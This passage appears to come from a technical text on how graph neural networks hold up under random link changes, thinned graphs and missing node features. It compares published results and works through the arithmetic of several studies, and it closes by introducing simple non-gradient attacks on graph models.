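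The example assumes that the classes are equally large, that all the original neighbours share the node's class and that every neighbour counts equally. In a graph with unequal classes, random links harm members of a large class less, because more of the new neighbours belong to it. A GCN gives less weight to neighbours with many links. If one of the contacts has four ordinary neighbours with four links each, a perturbator with 104 links gets about 4% of the total weight, compared with 17% under plain averaging. This protects the contacts as long as there are few perturbators.

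A second layer increases the effect of widespread noise. If every node gains four random links, the links also dilute the neighbours' averages, and the same-class share after two rounds of averaging is about 41% instead of 62%. A node's own class still has the largest share, since each other class has about 10%.

Real neighbours do not dilute the effect of a false link when a node's class depends on the shape of its surroundings, because one false link changes the pattern that defines the class. Fox and Rajamanickam tested GIN, a GNN that adds up neighbours' features instead of averaging them, on an artificial graph of 2,664 nodes, a ring with 333 small "houses" attached. They defined six classes by position, such as the roof of a house, and the only feature was each node's number of links. GIN classified the clean graph almost perfectly. After they added 25% more links at random and retrained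 the model, its average F1 score over 50 trials fell below 50%. The added links gave an average of 0.75 false neighbours per node, practically the same as in the Cora example. Adding links only between nearby nodes was no safer than adding them across the whole graph. With 15% added links, using more labels improved the median score until it levelled off at 70–72%.

### Additions, deletions and rewiring

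Random deletions leave the homophily ratio $h$ unchanged on average, because they remove same-class and other links in proportion. Adding a fraction $p$ of links lowers it to $(h + p/C)/(1+p)$, and rewiring the same fraction lowers it to $(1-p)h + p/C$. With a 30% budget on Cora, $h$ therefore stays at 0.81 under deletions but falls to 0.66 under additions and 0.61 under rewiring.

*G-NAC* shows how much more damage rewiring links can do than deleting them. Its graphs link each data point to its nearest neighbours, and the task is to recover known groups without labels. The score is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true groups and about 0 for chance. Deleting half the links left the average score at 0.80, while rewiring 5% lowered it to 0.67 and rewiring half lowered it to 0.42. A nearest-neighbour graph has many redundant links within each group, so losing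 some of them has little effect, but false links between groups can merge them.

Adding links also did more harm than deleting them in *AdvSynGNN* (2026), which measured how well a GCN ranked candidate answers on a large graph of proteins. Deleting 5% of the links lowered the score by 3.2% of its clean value, and adding 5% lowered it by 4.8%. Doing both lowered it by 8.0%, almost exactly the sum of the two separate drops.

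Mara and colleagues found that how adding, deleting and rewiring links rank in harm depends on the share of links changed. They tested nine methods that turn each node into a list of numbers using only the links, and then trained a simple classifier on these numbers. They changed the links before training. On Citeseer, additions did more harm than deletions when up to about 20% of links were changed, but deletions did more harm when the share was large. This is because adding 90% more links leaves all the real ones in place, whereas deleting 90% leaves only a tenth of them. At 20%, rewiring did the most harm of the three, partly because rewiring one link removes a real link and adds a false one. A fair comparison would count it as two changes.

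These methods use only links, whereas GNNs that also use features can tolerate deletions much better. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) deleted half the links at random in four graphs. GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, lost 1.5 percentage points on average, while DeepWalk, which uses only links, lost 9.6. Similarly, in the payment networks of *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), information from GNNs still improved predictions after random deletion of half the links, while measures of proximity over several steps lost value fastest.

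Recording errors can damage features too, and a model that tolerates errors in links does not necessarily tolerate errors in features. In tests by Guo and colleagues, UniGraph2, a model pretrained on many graphs, lost 1.4 points when half the links were removed but 5.2 points under the strongest random feature noise they tested. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that GIN's accuracy on Cora was 67.8% with moderate feature noise and 54.5% with noise twice as strong.

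### Accuracy as the noise increases

Lei and colleagues provide a useful earlier set of results with mixed changes. They added or deleted links with equal probability and trained each model on the damaged graph. EvenNet is their own GNN, which uses only neighbours an even number of steps away. On Cora, its accuracy was 82.4% with a budget of 20%, 79.0% with 40% and 76.0% with 60%. On the much larger OGB-arXiv graph, they included an undefended GCN:

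| Model | 20% changed | 40% changed | 60% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 64.07 | 60.96 | 58.45 |
| EvenNet | 64.18 | 61.20 | 58.97 |
| EGCNGuard | 64.52 | 60.81 | 57.18 |

Accuracy declines gradually, and the special designs hardly help. EGCNGuard, a faster version of GNNGuard, had the highest accuracy of the three at 20% and the lowest at 60%. Clean accuracies from the same runs would make the comparison more informative, because the first 20% of changes may have reduced accuracy more than the next 20%.

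Another approach is to add noise during training so that the model learns to tolerate it. In *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added small random disturbances to a GNN's features, links, weights or hidden layers. They then tested GCN and GAT models on Citeseer and Chameleon with up to 30% more links added at random. All the noise-trained models did better than ordinarily trained ones over this range, and disturbing the hidden layers worked best.

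Part of that advantage existed without any false links, though. On clean Chameleon, disturbing the hidden layers raised GCN accuracy from 64.6% to 67.9%, and on clean Citeseer from 76.7% to 78.0%. A model can therefore stay ahead under noise just because it was more accurate to begin with. To measure robustness, a tester should compare how far each model drops from its own clean accuracy, and report the final accuracy next to that drop.

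### Models that hardly use the graph

GNNGuard withstood every attack on Chameleon only because it had discarded the graph. In *Informed, but Not Always Improved*, Coşkun, Siegl and colleagues (2025) found something similar in cancer research. The nodes in their graphs are mostly genes, and the links are known interactions between them. Each patient sample supplies different measurements for the same graph. The model predicts the sample's cancer subtype, so it classifies whole graphs rather than single nodes.

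Coşkun and colleagues tested two published GNN models, Li24 and MPK-GNN. Removing every link left accuracy nearly unchanged in almost all cases, and the largest loss was 1.4%, because the models had learned to rely on the measurements and made little use of the interactions. Logistic regression, a simple method without access to the graph, was more accurate than both models in almost every setting. False links could still do harm. When the researchers added 160% more links, most training runs of a version of MPK-GNN without its MLP component ended near random guessing.

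To test models that do need the graph, Coşkun and colleagues built an artificial one with two clusters of 16 nodes. Every possible link exists within each cluster, and none exist between them. In each sample, the measurements in one cluster are slightly higher, and the model has to identify which cluster it is. The two distributions overlap by about 90%, so a single node's measurement is of little use, and pooling information within a cluster helps a lot. They trained GCN and GATv2, a later version of GAT, on damaged versions of this graph, with ten runs per setting.

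Both models tolerated the loss of up to 30% of the links and the addition of up to 40% more, even though every added link joined the two clusters. From 50% more links, some training runs still succeeded while others failed completely, and from 80% all of them ended at about 50% accuracy, which is chance for two classes. It is better to plot the individual runs than only their average, because an average accuracy of 75% over ten runs could come from ten mediocre models or from five perfect ones and five that learned nothing.

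The dilution calculation fits the collapse. With 40% added links, each node averages over itself, 15 neighbours from its own cluster and about 6 from the other, a same-cluster share of 73%. With 80% added links, the share is 57%. After the models' three layers of averaging, these shares fall to about 55% and 50.1%, and at 50.1% the two clusters look practically the same. The models did surprisingly well at 40%, which suggests that training can amplify a fairly small remaining difference.

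Concentrated errors were much more damaging than random ones. A GCN fell below the MLP baseline only after 70% of the links had been removed at random. Isolating two nodes had the same effect, although it removed at most 24% of the links. Moving three nodes to the wrong cluster was also enough. Random deletions usually leave a node some route to the rest of its cluster, but an isolated node can neither send nor receive information. Real errors are often concentrated too, since biologists have studied some genes far less than others.

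### What stability theory bounds

A stability bound is a mathematical limit on how far a GNN's output can move when its graph changes slightly. Gao, Prorok and Isufi (2023), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Representational Capacity in Graph Neural Networks*, prove such bounds for a broad family of GNNs that includes GCN, GIN and GAT. For the basic operation that combines values across the graph, called a graph filter, one of their results is

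$$\lVert H(x, S) - H(x, \tilde{S}) \rVert_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{n}\; C_L \,\lVert x \rVert_2\, \epsilon + O(\epsilon^2)$$

Here $x$ contains one feature value for each of the $n$ nodes, and the matrices $S$ and $\tilde{S}$ describe the clean and changed graphs. The left side is the total change in the output. On the right, $\epsilon$ is the size of the change relative to the graph, and $C_L$ measures how sensitive the filter is to such changes. The last term is negligible when $\epsilon$ is small, so halving a small change roughly halves the limit. Gao and colleagues also show that GNNs with fewer free parameters are more stable, so a model that can fit more complicated patterns may be more sensitive to errors in the graph.

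Bounding the change in the output does not guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. Even a tiny change can flip the prediction for a node whose two leading classes are nearly tied, though a confident prediction may stay the same after a large one. The bound can also be very loose. The same result assumes that the filter never amplifies its input, so the two outputs can never differ by more than $2\lVert x \rVert_2$. On Cora, $2\sqrt{n}$ is about 104, so if $C_L$ is 1, the bound improves on that limit only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.02.

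Looseness is partly the price of covering the worst case, meaning the feature values for which a given change in the graph does the most harm. Real features may look nothing like that. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead calculate the average change over the features that the data typically contain:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert E_g X \rVert^2 = \langle K,\, E_g^{\top} E_g \rangle$$

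The matrix $E_g$ is the difference between the filter on the clean graph and the filter on the changed graph. $K$ contains, for each pair of nodes, the average product of their feature values, which is large and positive when the two nodes tend to have similar values. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and summing the results. The formula is exact for a single filter, but for a GNN with several layers Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit.

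The average is over features for a fixed set of changed links, so a tester still has to average over many random sets of links to estimate the effect of random linking.

The formula gives another reason why concentrated changes can be severe. Consider a filter that adds up the neighbours' values, and suppose each node's average squared value is 1. Two false links between four different people, such as Ann–Dan and Ben–Eva, produce an average squared change of 4. If both links go to Ann instead, the total also includes twice the entry of $K$ for Dan and Eva. If that entry is 0.8 because both are music fans, the total is 5.6. The total is higher because Dan and Eva change Ann's value in the same direction, whereas opposite values would partly cancel out. A GCN's weighting reduces this effect but does not remove it.

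### Random changes compared with chosen ones

A model that passes a random test tolerates ordinary noise of the kind, amount and placement that the tester tried. That is useful to an operator whose main problem is careless users or unreliable records. It does not show that the model would resist an attacker, who can search for the few changes that would alter its predictions.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two directly. They trained ten models of each type on clean Cora and then changed 1,000 pairs of nodes, linking those without a link and unlinking the others. One version picked the pairs at random, and the other optimised them for the largest average change in the output. Accuracy in percent:

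| Model | Clean | Random changes | Optimised changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.06 | 78.30 | 77.88 |
| SGC (a GCN without nonlinearities) | 80.33 | 78.12 | 77.49 |
| GIN (simplified) | 74.92 | 71.75 | 56.67 |

GIN lost only 1.4 points more than GCN under random changes, but 16 points more under optimised changes. The optimisation did not use the labels, so the small losses of GCN and SGC do not prove that they are safe from an attack aimed at their predictions. On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules in two classes, randomly changing 5% of the links raised GCN accuracy from 70.0% to 73.2%, while optimised changes cut it to 42.9%.

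Models can also rank differently under random changes than under deliberate attacks. In Lei and colleagues' tests on Cora with a 20% budget, a GNN called pGNN was the most accurate under random changes, at 83.5%, with EvenNet at 82.4%. Under Metattack, a gradient-based global attack, pGNN fell to 72.7% and EvenNet to 77.7%.

Even with more random draws, a test can easily miss changes that an attacker could use. A Cora paper with four links could be falsely linked to about 2,700 other papers, which gives 3.65 million possible pairs of false links. If one pair in 10,000 would flip the prediction, 365 pairs would do so. An attacker needs only one of them, but a tester who tries 50 random pairs has a 0.5% chance of finding any.

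## Removing most links and features

GAT lost only 1.5 percentage points when Guo and colleagues deleted half the links in their graphs. But random deletion across a whole graph leaves most nodes with some links and all of their features, while a new user may have only one friend and no posts. A separate test is needed to show whether a GNN can classify nodes with so few links and features.

### Thinning a graph and stripping a node

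A thinning test measures how many links a model needs overall.

1. Choose a rule for removing links and the share to remove.
2. Apply the rule to the whole graph and leave the features alone.
3. Train a new model on the thinned graph, with the same training, validation and test nodes as before.
4. Divide its test accuracy by the accuracy of the same kind of model on the full graph.
5. Repeat with larger shares and new random draws.

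A stripping test measures how well a finished model handles nodes about which it knows very little.

1. Train the model on the full graph and fix its weights.
2. Choose target nodes among the test nodes, and record the model's accuracy on exactly these nodes.
3. Remove most or all of their links and features. Decide what the model receives in place of a missing feature, usually a zero or the feature's average.
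4. Predict again without retraining.
5. Score the stripped nodes on their own, grouped by the number of links they have left. Score their former neighbours separately, because they have lost a link too.

Thinning simulates records that are incomplete throughout the graph, or data that an operator has cut to save memory. Stripping simulates new users and users whose histories were deleted, as in Zhuang and Al Hasan's sparsity scenario, where the chosen nodes lost 90% of their links and all of their features. As with perturbators, a score over all test nodes can hide harm to a few stripped nodes.

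### How far a whole graph can be thinned

In large graphs, most links can go. Song, Duvignau and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Neighbors Matter*, wanted to make GNNs cheaper to train. They built a framework called Bonsai and used it to test four removal rules with four models (GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and the graph transformer SGFormer) on six graphs, the largest of which has more than a billion links. The rules are:

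- Random keeps each link with a fixed probability.
- K-Neighbor lets each node pick up to $k$ of its links at random, and keeps a link if either end picked it.
- Local Degree works the same way, except that each node picks the links to its best-connected neighbours.
- Rank Degree starts from the training nodes and adds well-connected neighbours until it has a set number of nodes. It keeps only links among these, so every other node ends up isolated.

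On Products, a graph of items that Amazon customers buy together, removing 83.3% of the links with K-Neighbor lowered GCN accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. GraphSAGE came within 1% of its full-graph accuracy up to eight times faster. On PubMed, random removal raised GAT's accuracy from 73% to 78%. With Rank Degree, however, accuracy fell sharply on the larger graphs.

Products has about 62 million links among 2.4 million items, or roughly 50 per item. Removing 83.3% of the links still leaves an average of eight per item, twice as many as a paper has in the full Cora graph. A tester should report the number of links left per node along with the share removed, because the share alone can make the removal sound more drastic than it is.

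Song and colleagues report the highest test accuracy that a model reached at any point in training. This inflates the scores on both the full and the thinned graphs, so the differences between them are more informative than the scores themselves. They also found that each of the four models did better on at least one thinned graph than on the original, but with so many combinations of rule, strength and graph, a few such results could be due to chance.

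The random rule can also remove fewer links than its keep probability suggests. Many datasets store each link twice, once per direction. Bonsai randomly decides whether to keep each copy, independently of the other, so a link disappears only if both copies are removed. Keeping each copy with a probability of 50% therefore removes 25% of the links. Song and colleagues avoid this confusion by counting unique undirected links when they report how much a rule removed.

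Removing data lowers accuracy more on small, sparse graphs. In *Learning on Incomplete Graphs*, Hassan and Arifuzzaman compared seven rules on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed with three models (GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT) at eleven strengths, and trained each of the 693 configurations five times. The table gives the percentage of full-graph accuracy that the models kept, averaged first over all settings and then over only those that removed at least 70% of the links.

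| Rule | Links it keeps | All settings | 70% or more removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k similarity | Each node's links to its most similar neighbours | 94.63 | 83.33 |
| Spectral | Links that matter most for connections across the whole graph | 91.49 | 82.17 |
| Random | A random share | 90.42 | 81.97 |
| Similarity threshold | Links between nodes more similar than a global cut-off | 89.83 | 81.17 |
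| Local degree | Each node's links to its best-connected neighbours | 87.59 | 82.53 |
| Hub pruning | Links that avoid the best-connected nodes | 84.07 | 81.45 |
| k-core | Links within a densely connected core | 82.69 | 76.46 |

Top-k similarity beats random removal by 1.4 points when at least 70% of the links are removed. Its lead is much larger in the first column of figures, but there the two rules did not remove the same number of links. The rules based on $k$ used values from 1 to 10, and a limit of ten neighbours removes almost no links from a graph whose nodes have four neighbours on average.

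Keeping 82% of the accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds. A GCN retrained without any links is an MLP, and by Kipf and Welling's figures an MLP reaches 68% of GCN accuracy on Cora, 66% on Citeseer and 90% on PubMed. Hassan and Arifuzzaman found PubMed the most tolerant graph, keeping 94% of accuracy on average against 84% on Cora, but most of that tolerance would remain if PubMed had no links.

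A better choice of links may help at moderate strengths. The rule that Das, Navuluru and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffold*, propose starts from a spanning forest, a minimal set of links that keeps every connected part of the graph connected. Each omitted link then has a detour, the shortest path between its two ends over the links kept so far. If the forest contains Ann–Ben and Ben–Carla, the detour for Ann–Carla goes through Ben and has a length of 2. Scaffold gives each omitted link $e$ the score

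$$s(e) = \frac{D(e)}{D_{\max}} \cdot \frac{C(e)}{C_{\max}}$$

where $D(e)$ is the length of the detour and $C(e)$ measures how many other detours share its links. Dividing by the largest values puts both on the same scale. The basic version adds back the link with the highest score, recomputes the detours and repeats until it reaches the budget. Faster versions recompute less often.

Das and colleagues tested Scaffold on 19 graphs, six of them heterophilous. It came within one percentage point of full-graph performance on 12 graphs with 30% of the links, and on 16 with 50%. One version draws new thinned graphs during training and predicts on the union of the best ones, so its predictions can use more links than the stated share. On a graph like Cora, a forest that keeps everything connected needs about half of the links, so 30% is too few. Das and colleagues also prove limits on how much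 thinning distorts distances in the graph, but note that these limits do not guarantee accuracy.

### Why a stripped node is a harder case

None of these three studies shows that a GNN can classify a stripped node. Their nodes kept all their features, and the models in the results above trained on thinned graphs, so the weights could adjust to having fewer neighbours. Song and colleagues also trained models on the full graph and tested them on thinned graphs without retraining, but those nodes kept their features too. K-Neighbor and Local Degree also leave at least one link to every node that had any, as does Scaffold when the budget covers the whole forest. The only rule in Bonsai that deliberately leaves nodes isolated failed.

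Random removal isolates more nodes in graphs where most nodes have few links. With 83.3% of the links gone, a Cora paper with four links has a 48% chance (0.833⁴) of losing all of them. For an item with 50 links, the chance is about 1 in 9,000. A tester can score the isolated nodes of a thinned graph separately, although these nodes still benefit from a retrained model.

If a model isn't retrained after links are removed, an isolated node is unfamiliar input even when it keeps all its features. A GCN trained on Cora learns from features averaged over each paper and its neighbours, of which there are about four. An isolated paper's own features get the full weight instead of roughly a fifth, so the prediction depends on them alone, even when they are too weak or noisy to identify the class.

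### Why a value is missing

Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, studied the opposite case, in which features are missing but the links and training labels remain. They use a mask $M$, a table of the same shape as the features $X$, with a 1 for each missing entry and a 0 for each known one. The meaning of a missing entry depends on why it is missing.

Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the gaps have nothing to do with the features or labels, for example because a server lost random records. In symbols, $P(M \mid X, Y) = P(M)$, where $Y$ stands for the labels. Values are missing at random (MAR) under a weaker condition: the gaps may depend on the known values, but not on the missing ones or, once the features are given, on the label. In both cases the best possible prediction is

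$$P(Y \mid X_{\text{obs}}, M) = \int P(Y \mid X)\, P(X_{\text{miss}} \mid X_{\text{obs}})\, dX_{\text{miss}}$$

A model should consider every plausible set of missing values, predict the label for each, and average the predictions, weighting each by how plausible its set is. The mask does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so the pattern of missing values gives an ideal model no extra information.

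Values are missing not at random (MNAR) if the gaps depend on the hidden values or on the label. Suppose 60% of music fans but only 10% of sports fans hide their posts about music, and the two groups are equally large. The probability that a user who hides these posts is a music fan is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. A model that fills the gap with an average discards this evidence.

Most earlier tests used only the first two of the following mechanisms. Ferrini and colleagues added the other three.

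| Mechanism | What disappears | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Each entry with the same probability | MCAR |
| Whole-node | All features of randomly chosen nodes | MCAR |
| Informative columns | Entries of features that reveal more about the label, with higher probability | MCAR |
| High values | Unusually large values, with higher probability | MNAR |
| Class-dependent | Values that help identify the node's own class, with higher probability | MNAR |

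Of the kinds of missing data, a node with no features is the most like a new user with no history. But the node keeps its links, and in the main experiments the model has already trained on a graph with the same kind and share of gaps before it is tested.

### Filling the gaps

The methods in the comparison differ in what they put in place of a missing value.

- The simplest put in a zero, or the mean or median of the feature.
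- FP (feature propagation) spreads known values along the links until neighbouring nodes have similar values.
- PCFI does this too, but trusts a filled value less the further it is from a known one.
- FairAC combines the neighbours' information with learned weights.
- GOODIE combines filled-in features with labels that it spreads along the links.
- GCNmf and GSPN model the distribution of the features, so that they can average over possible values instead of choosing one.

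If Ann's music share were missing, FP would fill it with 0.15, the mean of Ben's 0.1 and Carla's 0.2, although the true value is 0.6. This error would help the classifier, because it makes Ann look more like the sports fan she is. On a homophilous graph, an imputation method can therefore improve classification without recovering the true values.

### Why Cora makes every method look robust

With uniform gaps, most methods' F1 scores on Cora barely change until 90% of the entries are missing. The table gives the F1 scores Ferrini and colleagues measured for three methods, with uniform and whole-node gaps.

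| Missing | Zeros, uniform | Zeros, whole-node | FP, uniform | FP, whole-node | PCFI, uniform | PCFI, whole-node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.868 |
| 50% | 0.856 | 0.841 | 0.882 | 0.854 | 0.882 | 0.858 |
| 80% | 0.835 | 0.760 | 0.864 | 0.836 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| 90% | 0.826 | 0.661 | 0.860 | 0.806 | 0.856 | 0.836 |
| 99% | 0.655 | 0.294 | 0.066 | 0.606 | 0.065 | 0.792 |

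Ferrini and colleagues conclude that performance on such data drops only once about 85–90% of it is missing. This conclusion fits uniformly missing values better than cases where whole nodes are blank. With whole nodes blank, zero-filling had already lost 10 points on Cora at 80% missingness, and its score on Citeseer fell from 0.726 to 0.553.

They explain the apparent robustness by sparsity. A Cora paper has 1,433 features, one per word in the vocabulary, and 98.73% of all entries are zero, so a typical paper contains only about 18 of the words. If nearly everything is zero anyway, hiding half of it should cost little. To support this, Ferrini and colleagues prove a limit on the information lost. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the mutual information between features and labels, which measures in bits how much the features reveal about the labels. For $n$ nodes with $d$ yes-or-no features,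 of which a share $s$ is zero on average, uniform gaps with probability $\mu$ give

$$-\,n\,d\,\mu\,h_2(s) \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; 0, \qquad h_2(s) = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

The bound depends on sparsity through $h_2$, the uncertainty about a single entry. This uncertainty is 1 bit when zeros and ones are equally common and approaches 0 when almost all entries are zero.

The bound is correct, but it is far too loose to explain the results. For Cora, $h_2(0.9873)$ is about 0.098 bits. At 50% missing, the most that a node can lose is therefore

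$$1{,}433 \times 0.5 \times 0.098 \approx 70 \text{ bits}$$

A label with seven possible classes contains at most $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits, so a guarantee that no more than 70 bits will be lost does not rule out losing all of them. The bound is informative only when fewer than about 2% of the entries are missing. The same calculation gives a bound of 131 bits for Citeseer, where a label contains at most 2.6 bits, and 117 bits for PubMed, where the maximum is 1.6.

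The bound is loose mainly because one step in the proof replaces the information that the missing words carry about the label with all the information they carry. This step would be exact only if the label identified the complete set of words, but most differences in vocabulary between papers are unrelated to which of the seven topics they belong to. Ferrini and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose in general.

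The bound also grows with the number of features, so it is not even lower for data like Cora. With 50% of values missing, five yes-or-no features that are each zero half the time would lose at most 2.5 bits per node, far below Cora's bound of 70.

The argument therefore rests on the experiments, which suggest that redundancy is a better explanation than sparsity. Many different words identify the same topic, and a GCN also reads the neighbours' words. A Cora paper and four neighbours have about 90 words between them. With 90% of the entries missing, about nine words are left, which may well be enough to recognise a topic. With 99% missing, fewer than one is left on average, and the scores drop somewhere between these two percentages. Ferrini and colleagues make a similar argument about embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from text. Embeddings have hardly any zeros,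 but they spread the same information over many numbers, so missing entries are a weak test of robustness there too.

### Data in which each value matters

To make gaps costly, Ferrini and colleagues assembled four graphs with few features and few zeros.

- SYNTHETIC has random features, and a fixed two-layer GCN computes the two classes from the complete features.
- AIR consists of air-quality stations with links between nearby ones. The features are pollution and weather measurements, and the task is to predict the level of fine dust.
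- ELECTRIC is a model of the Texas power grid. The task is to predict the voltage class of each connection point.
- TADPOLE consists of patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease, with clinical measurements as features and the diagnosis as the label.

The next table gives F1 scores for zero-filling with whole-node gaps.

| Graph | Nodes | Features | 0% missing | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
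| Cora | 2,708 | 1,433 | 0.862 | 0.857 | 0.841 | 0.661 |
| SYNTHETIC | 1,000 | 5 | 0.978 | 0.817 | 0.746 | 0.601 |
| AIR | 430 | 7 | 0.916 | 0.838 | 0.769 | 0.537 |
| ELECTRIC | 2,000 | 5 | 0.909 | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.374 |
| TADPOLE | 555 | 15 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.803 | 0.662 |

With 50% missing, the score drops by 15 to 23 points on three of the new graphs but by only 2 on Cora. A tester who used only citation graphs would miss most of this damage.

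TADPOLE behaves much more like Cora, probably because its links were built from its measurements. The data had no links, so each patient was linked to the patients with the most similar values in the most informative measurements. When a test hides those measurements, the links still contain some of the same information. A tester who builds a graph from features should hide the features before building the links, unless the real system would still have the links when the measurements are missing.

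### Telling the model what is missing

With zero-filling, the model cannot tell a missing value from a real zero. If Ann's music share is missing, her features become (0.4, 0), which describes someone who never posts about music. Ferrini and colleagues propose a simple baseline, GNNmim, that appends the mask to the features. Ann's input becomes (0.4, 0, 0, 1), where the final 1 marks the music share as missing. The rest of the model is an ordinary GNN, which can learn to ignore the zero or to treat the fact that the value is missing as evidence.

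Comparing GNNmim with zero-filling shows the effect of the mask most clearly. Ferrini and colleagues summarise each curve of F1 scores, from 0% to 99% missing, by the area under it. The figures below are averages of these areas over the five mechanisms.

| Method | SYNTHETIC | AIR | ELECTRIC | TADPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNmim | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Zeros | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
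| FP | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| PCFI | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GCNmf | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| FairAC | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The mask adds 17 points on ELECTRIC, 5 on AIR, 3 on SYNTHETIC and nothing on TADPOLE. It helps on ELECTRIC even with uniform gaps (0.80 with it, 0.64 without), where the pattern of gaps contains no information. This is compatible with the theory, which concerns an ideal model that averages over all plausible values, because a model that fills the gaps with zeros is far from that ideal. GNNmim is the most consistent method but not always the best, since GCNmf and FairAC both beat it on ELECTRIC.

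Results with uniform gaps poorly predict results under the other mechanisms. On SYNTHETIC, GOODIE had the best score of the ten methods with uniform gaps (0.77) but one of the worst with class-dependent gaps (0.59).

Ferrini and colleagues give no detailed GNNmim scores for Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, so their study doesn't show whether the mask helps with word features. Training choices can also affect GNNmim's scores as much as the mask does. With no values missing, GNNmim scored 0.983 on SYNTHETIC in most series but 0.886 in the one for informative columns, although the data should be identical when nothing is missing. The tuning had selected GraphSAGE layers in that series and GCN layers in the others, and GCN layers suit SYNTHETIC because a GCN produced its labels. A tester can quickly find such differences by comparing the scores at 0% missing.

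Tests on data with real gaps gave some support to GNNmim's idea. RelBench is a collection of large databases in which values are missing for unknown reasons, and its standard GNN fills them with averages. Adding the mask reduced the error from 0.424 to 0.375 when predicting the success of clinical trial sites. In another task on the same database, the error fell from 43.5 to 43.1, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. On a nearly complete database, the mask made no real difference.

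### When the gaps change after training

A hospital may train a model on old records that patients filled in selectively, then use it on automatic measurements with few gaps. Ferrini and colleagues imitated this by training with 50% of the entries missing not at random (MNAR) and testing with 0%, 25% or 50% missing uniformly.

More data at test time can make predictions worse. After training on data with high values missing, GSPN scored 0.55 on AIR when half of the test entries were missing, 0.42 when a quarter were, and 0.33 when the test data were complete. PCFI showed a similar pattern on ELECTRIC, with 0.75, 0.73 and 0.69. The scores fell because both methods had adapted to data with gaps.

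GNNmim uses the mask, which should make it especially vulnerable because it may have learned that a gap means a high value. It still did well on ELECTRIC, scoring 0.82, 0.87 and 0.92 as the test data became more complete. It did less well on TADPOLE after training with class-dependent gaps, scoring 0.74 with half of the test entries missing, compared with 0.82 for FP.

Ferrini and colleagues also report that methods usually had more difficulty with 25% of values missing under a changed mechanism than with 50% missing under an unchanged one. Their detailed scores support this only weakly. For the five methods they highlight, trained with high values missing, it holds in 11 of 20 comparisons, and in four of those the difference is below one point. The safest conclusion is that changing the pattern of missing values between training and testing can seriously harm some methods on some graphs.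 Testers who expect such a change should also test on complete data, which is easy to overlook because it seems like the easy case.

### When links and features are both gone

Links and features can substitute for each other. If Ann deletes all her posts but keeps her two friends, the GCN from the first section computes (0 + 0.9 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.57 for sport and (0 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.10 for music, and still classifies her correctly. If she keeps her posts but loses her friends, it computes 0.4 for sport and 0.6 for music, and misclassifies her. If she loses both, it computes zero for both classes.

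The same thing happens in a trained GCN. With no links and only zeros as features, all stripped nodes have the same input, so they all get the same class. The best such a model can do is choose the largest class, which would be right for 30% of the papers in Cora. FP and PCFI appear to fail this way in the Cora table, where they score 0.066 and 0.065. Predicting the largest class for every paper gives an F1 of 0.46 for that class and zero for the other six, an average of 0.066.

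A tester can estimate how much accuracy is still possible. Take a Cora paper with four links that loses all its features and each link with a probability of 90%. It keeps at least one link with a probability of 34%. Suppose a classifier knew the true class of a surviving neighbour and copied it, which is right about 81% of the time at Cora's homophily ratio, and otherwise guessed the largest class. Its expected accuracy would be

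$$0.34 \times 0.81 + 0.66 \times 0.30 \approx 0.48$$

A repair that uses only the stripped graph is unlikely to score much above 48% on such nodes, because the information needed to classify the rest has been lost. A method that scores far higher must get information from elsewhere, such as a prediction that the operator stored before the loss. A model that scores well below 30% does worse than a constant guess, and that part of its failure is avoidable. This seems to have happened to the GCN in Zhuang and Al Hasan's sparsity scenario, which apparently misclassified nearly every Cora node that had lost its features.

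When the damage is less extreme, the arithmetic is harder, but a tester can train a reference model on nodes with the same kind of gaps. If the reference model does well on the stripped nodes and the tested model does not, the remaining data held enough information and the tested model failed to use it. For example, in the 99% row for Cora, where all but about 27 of the 2,708 papers were blank, zero-filling scored 0.294, while PCFI reached 0.792 by spreading the remaining features along intact links.

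If the reference model also fails, it is more likely, but not certain, that the information has been lost. On SYNTHETIC with 90% of the nodes blank, all ten methods scored between 0.53 and 0.60, close to chance for two classes. But with 90% of the entries missing uniformly, GOODIE still scored 0.776, probably by using the labels of neighbouring nodes. Blanking whole nodes leaves those labels in place, so a method that relied on them more might have done better with blank nodes too.

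A node's lack of links and features may itself be informative. If most empty accounts on a network belonged to spammers, a model with a mask could learn to flag them. It would then flag every genuine newcomer too, so a tester should score new genuine users separately from new spammers.

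## Attacks that use no gradients

An attacker looks for the few changes to a graph that do the most harm, whereas random changes and missing records damage it without aim. The attacker does not need gradients (the rates at which the model's error changes with each link) to find these changes. The attacks in this section pick changes by following a rule, by trying them out, or by searching through combinations. They differ in how much the attacker must know and how often the attacker must run the tested model.

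### Random flips and simple rules

The simplest attack picks random pairs of nodes and flips each one, adding a link if the pair has none and removing the link if it has one. Random flips require no knowledge of the model and are the natural baseline. A more elaborate attack is useful only if it does more harm than this baseline on the same targets with the same number of flips.

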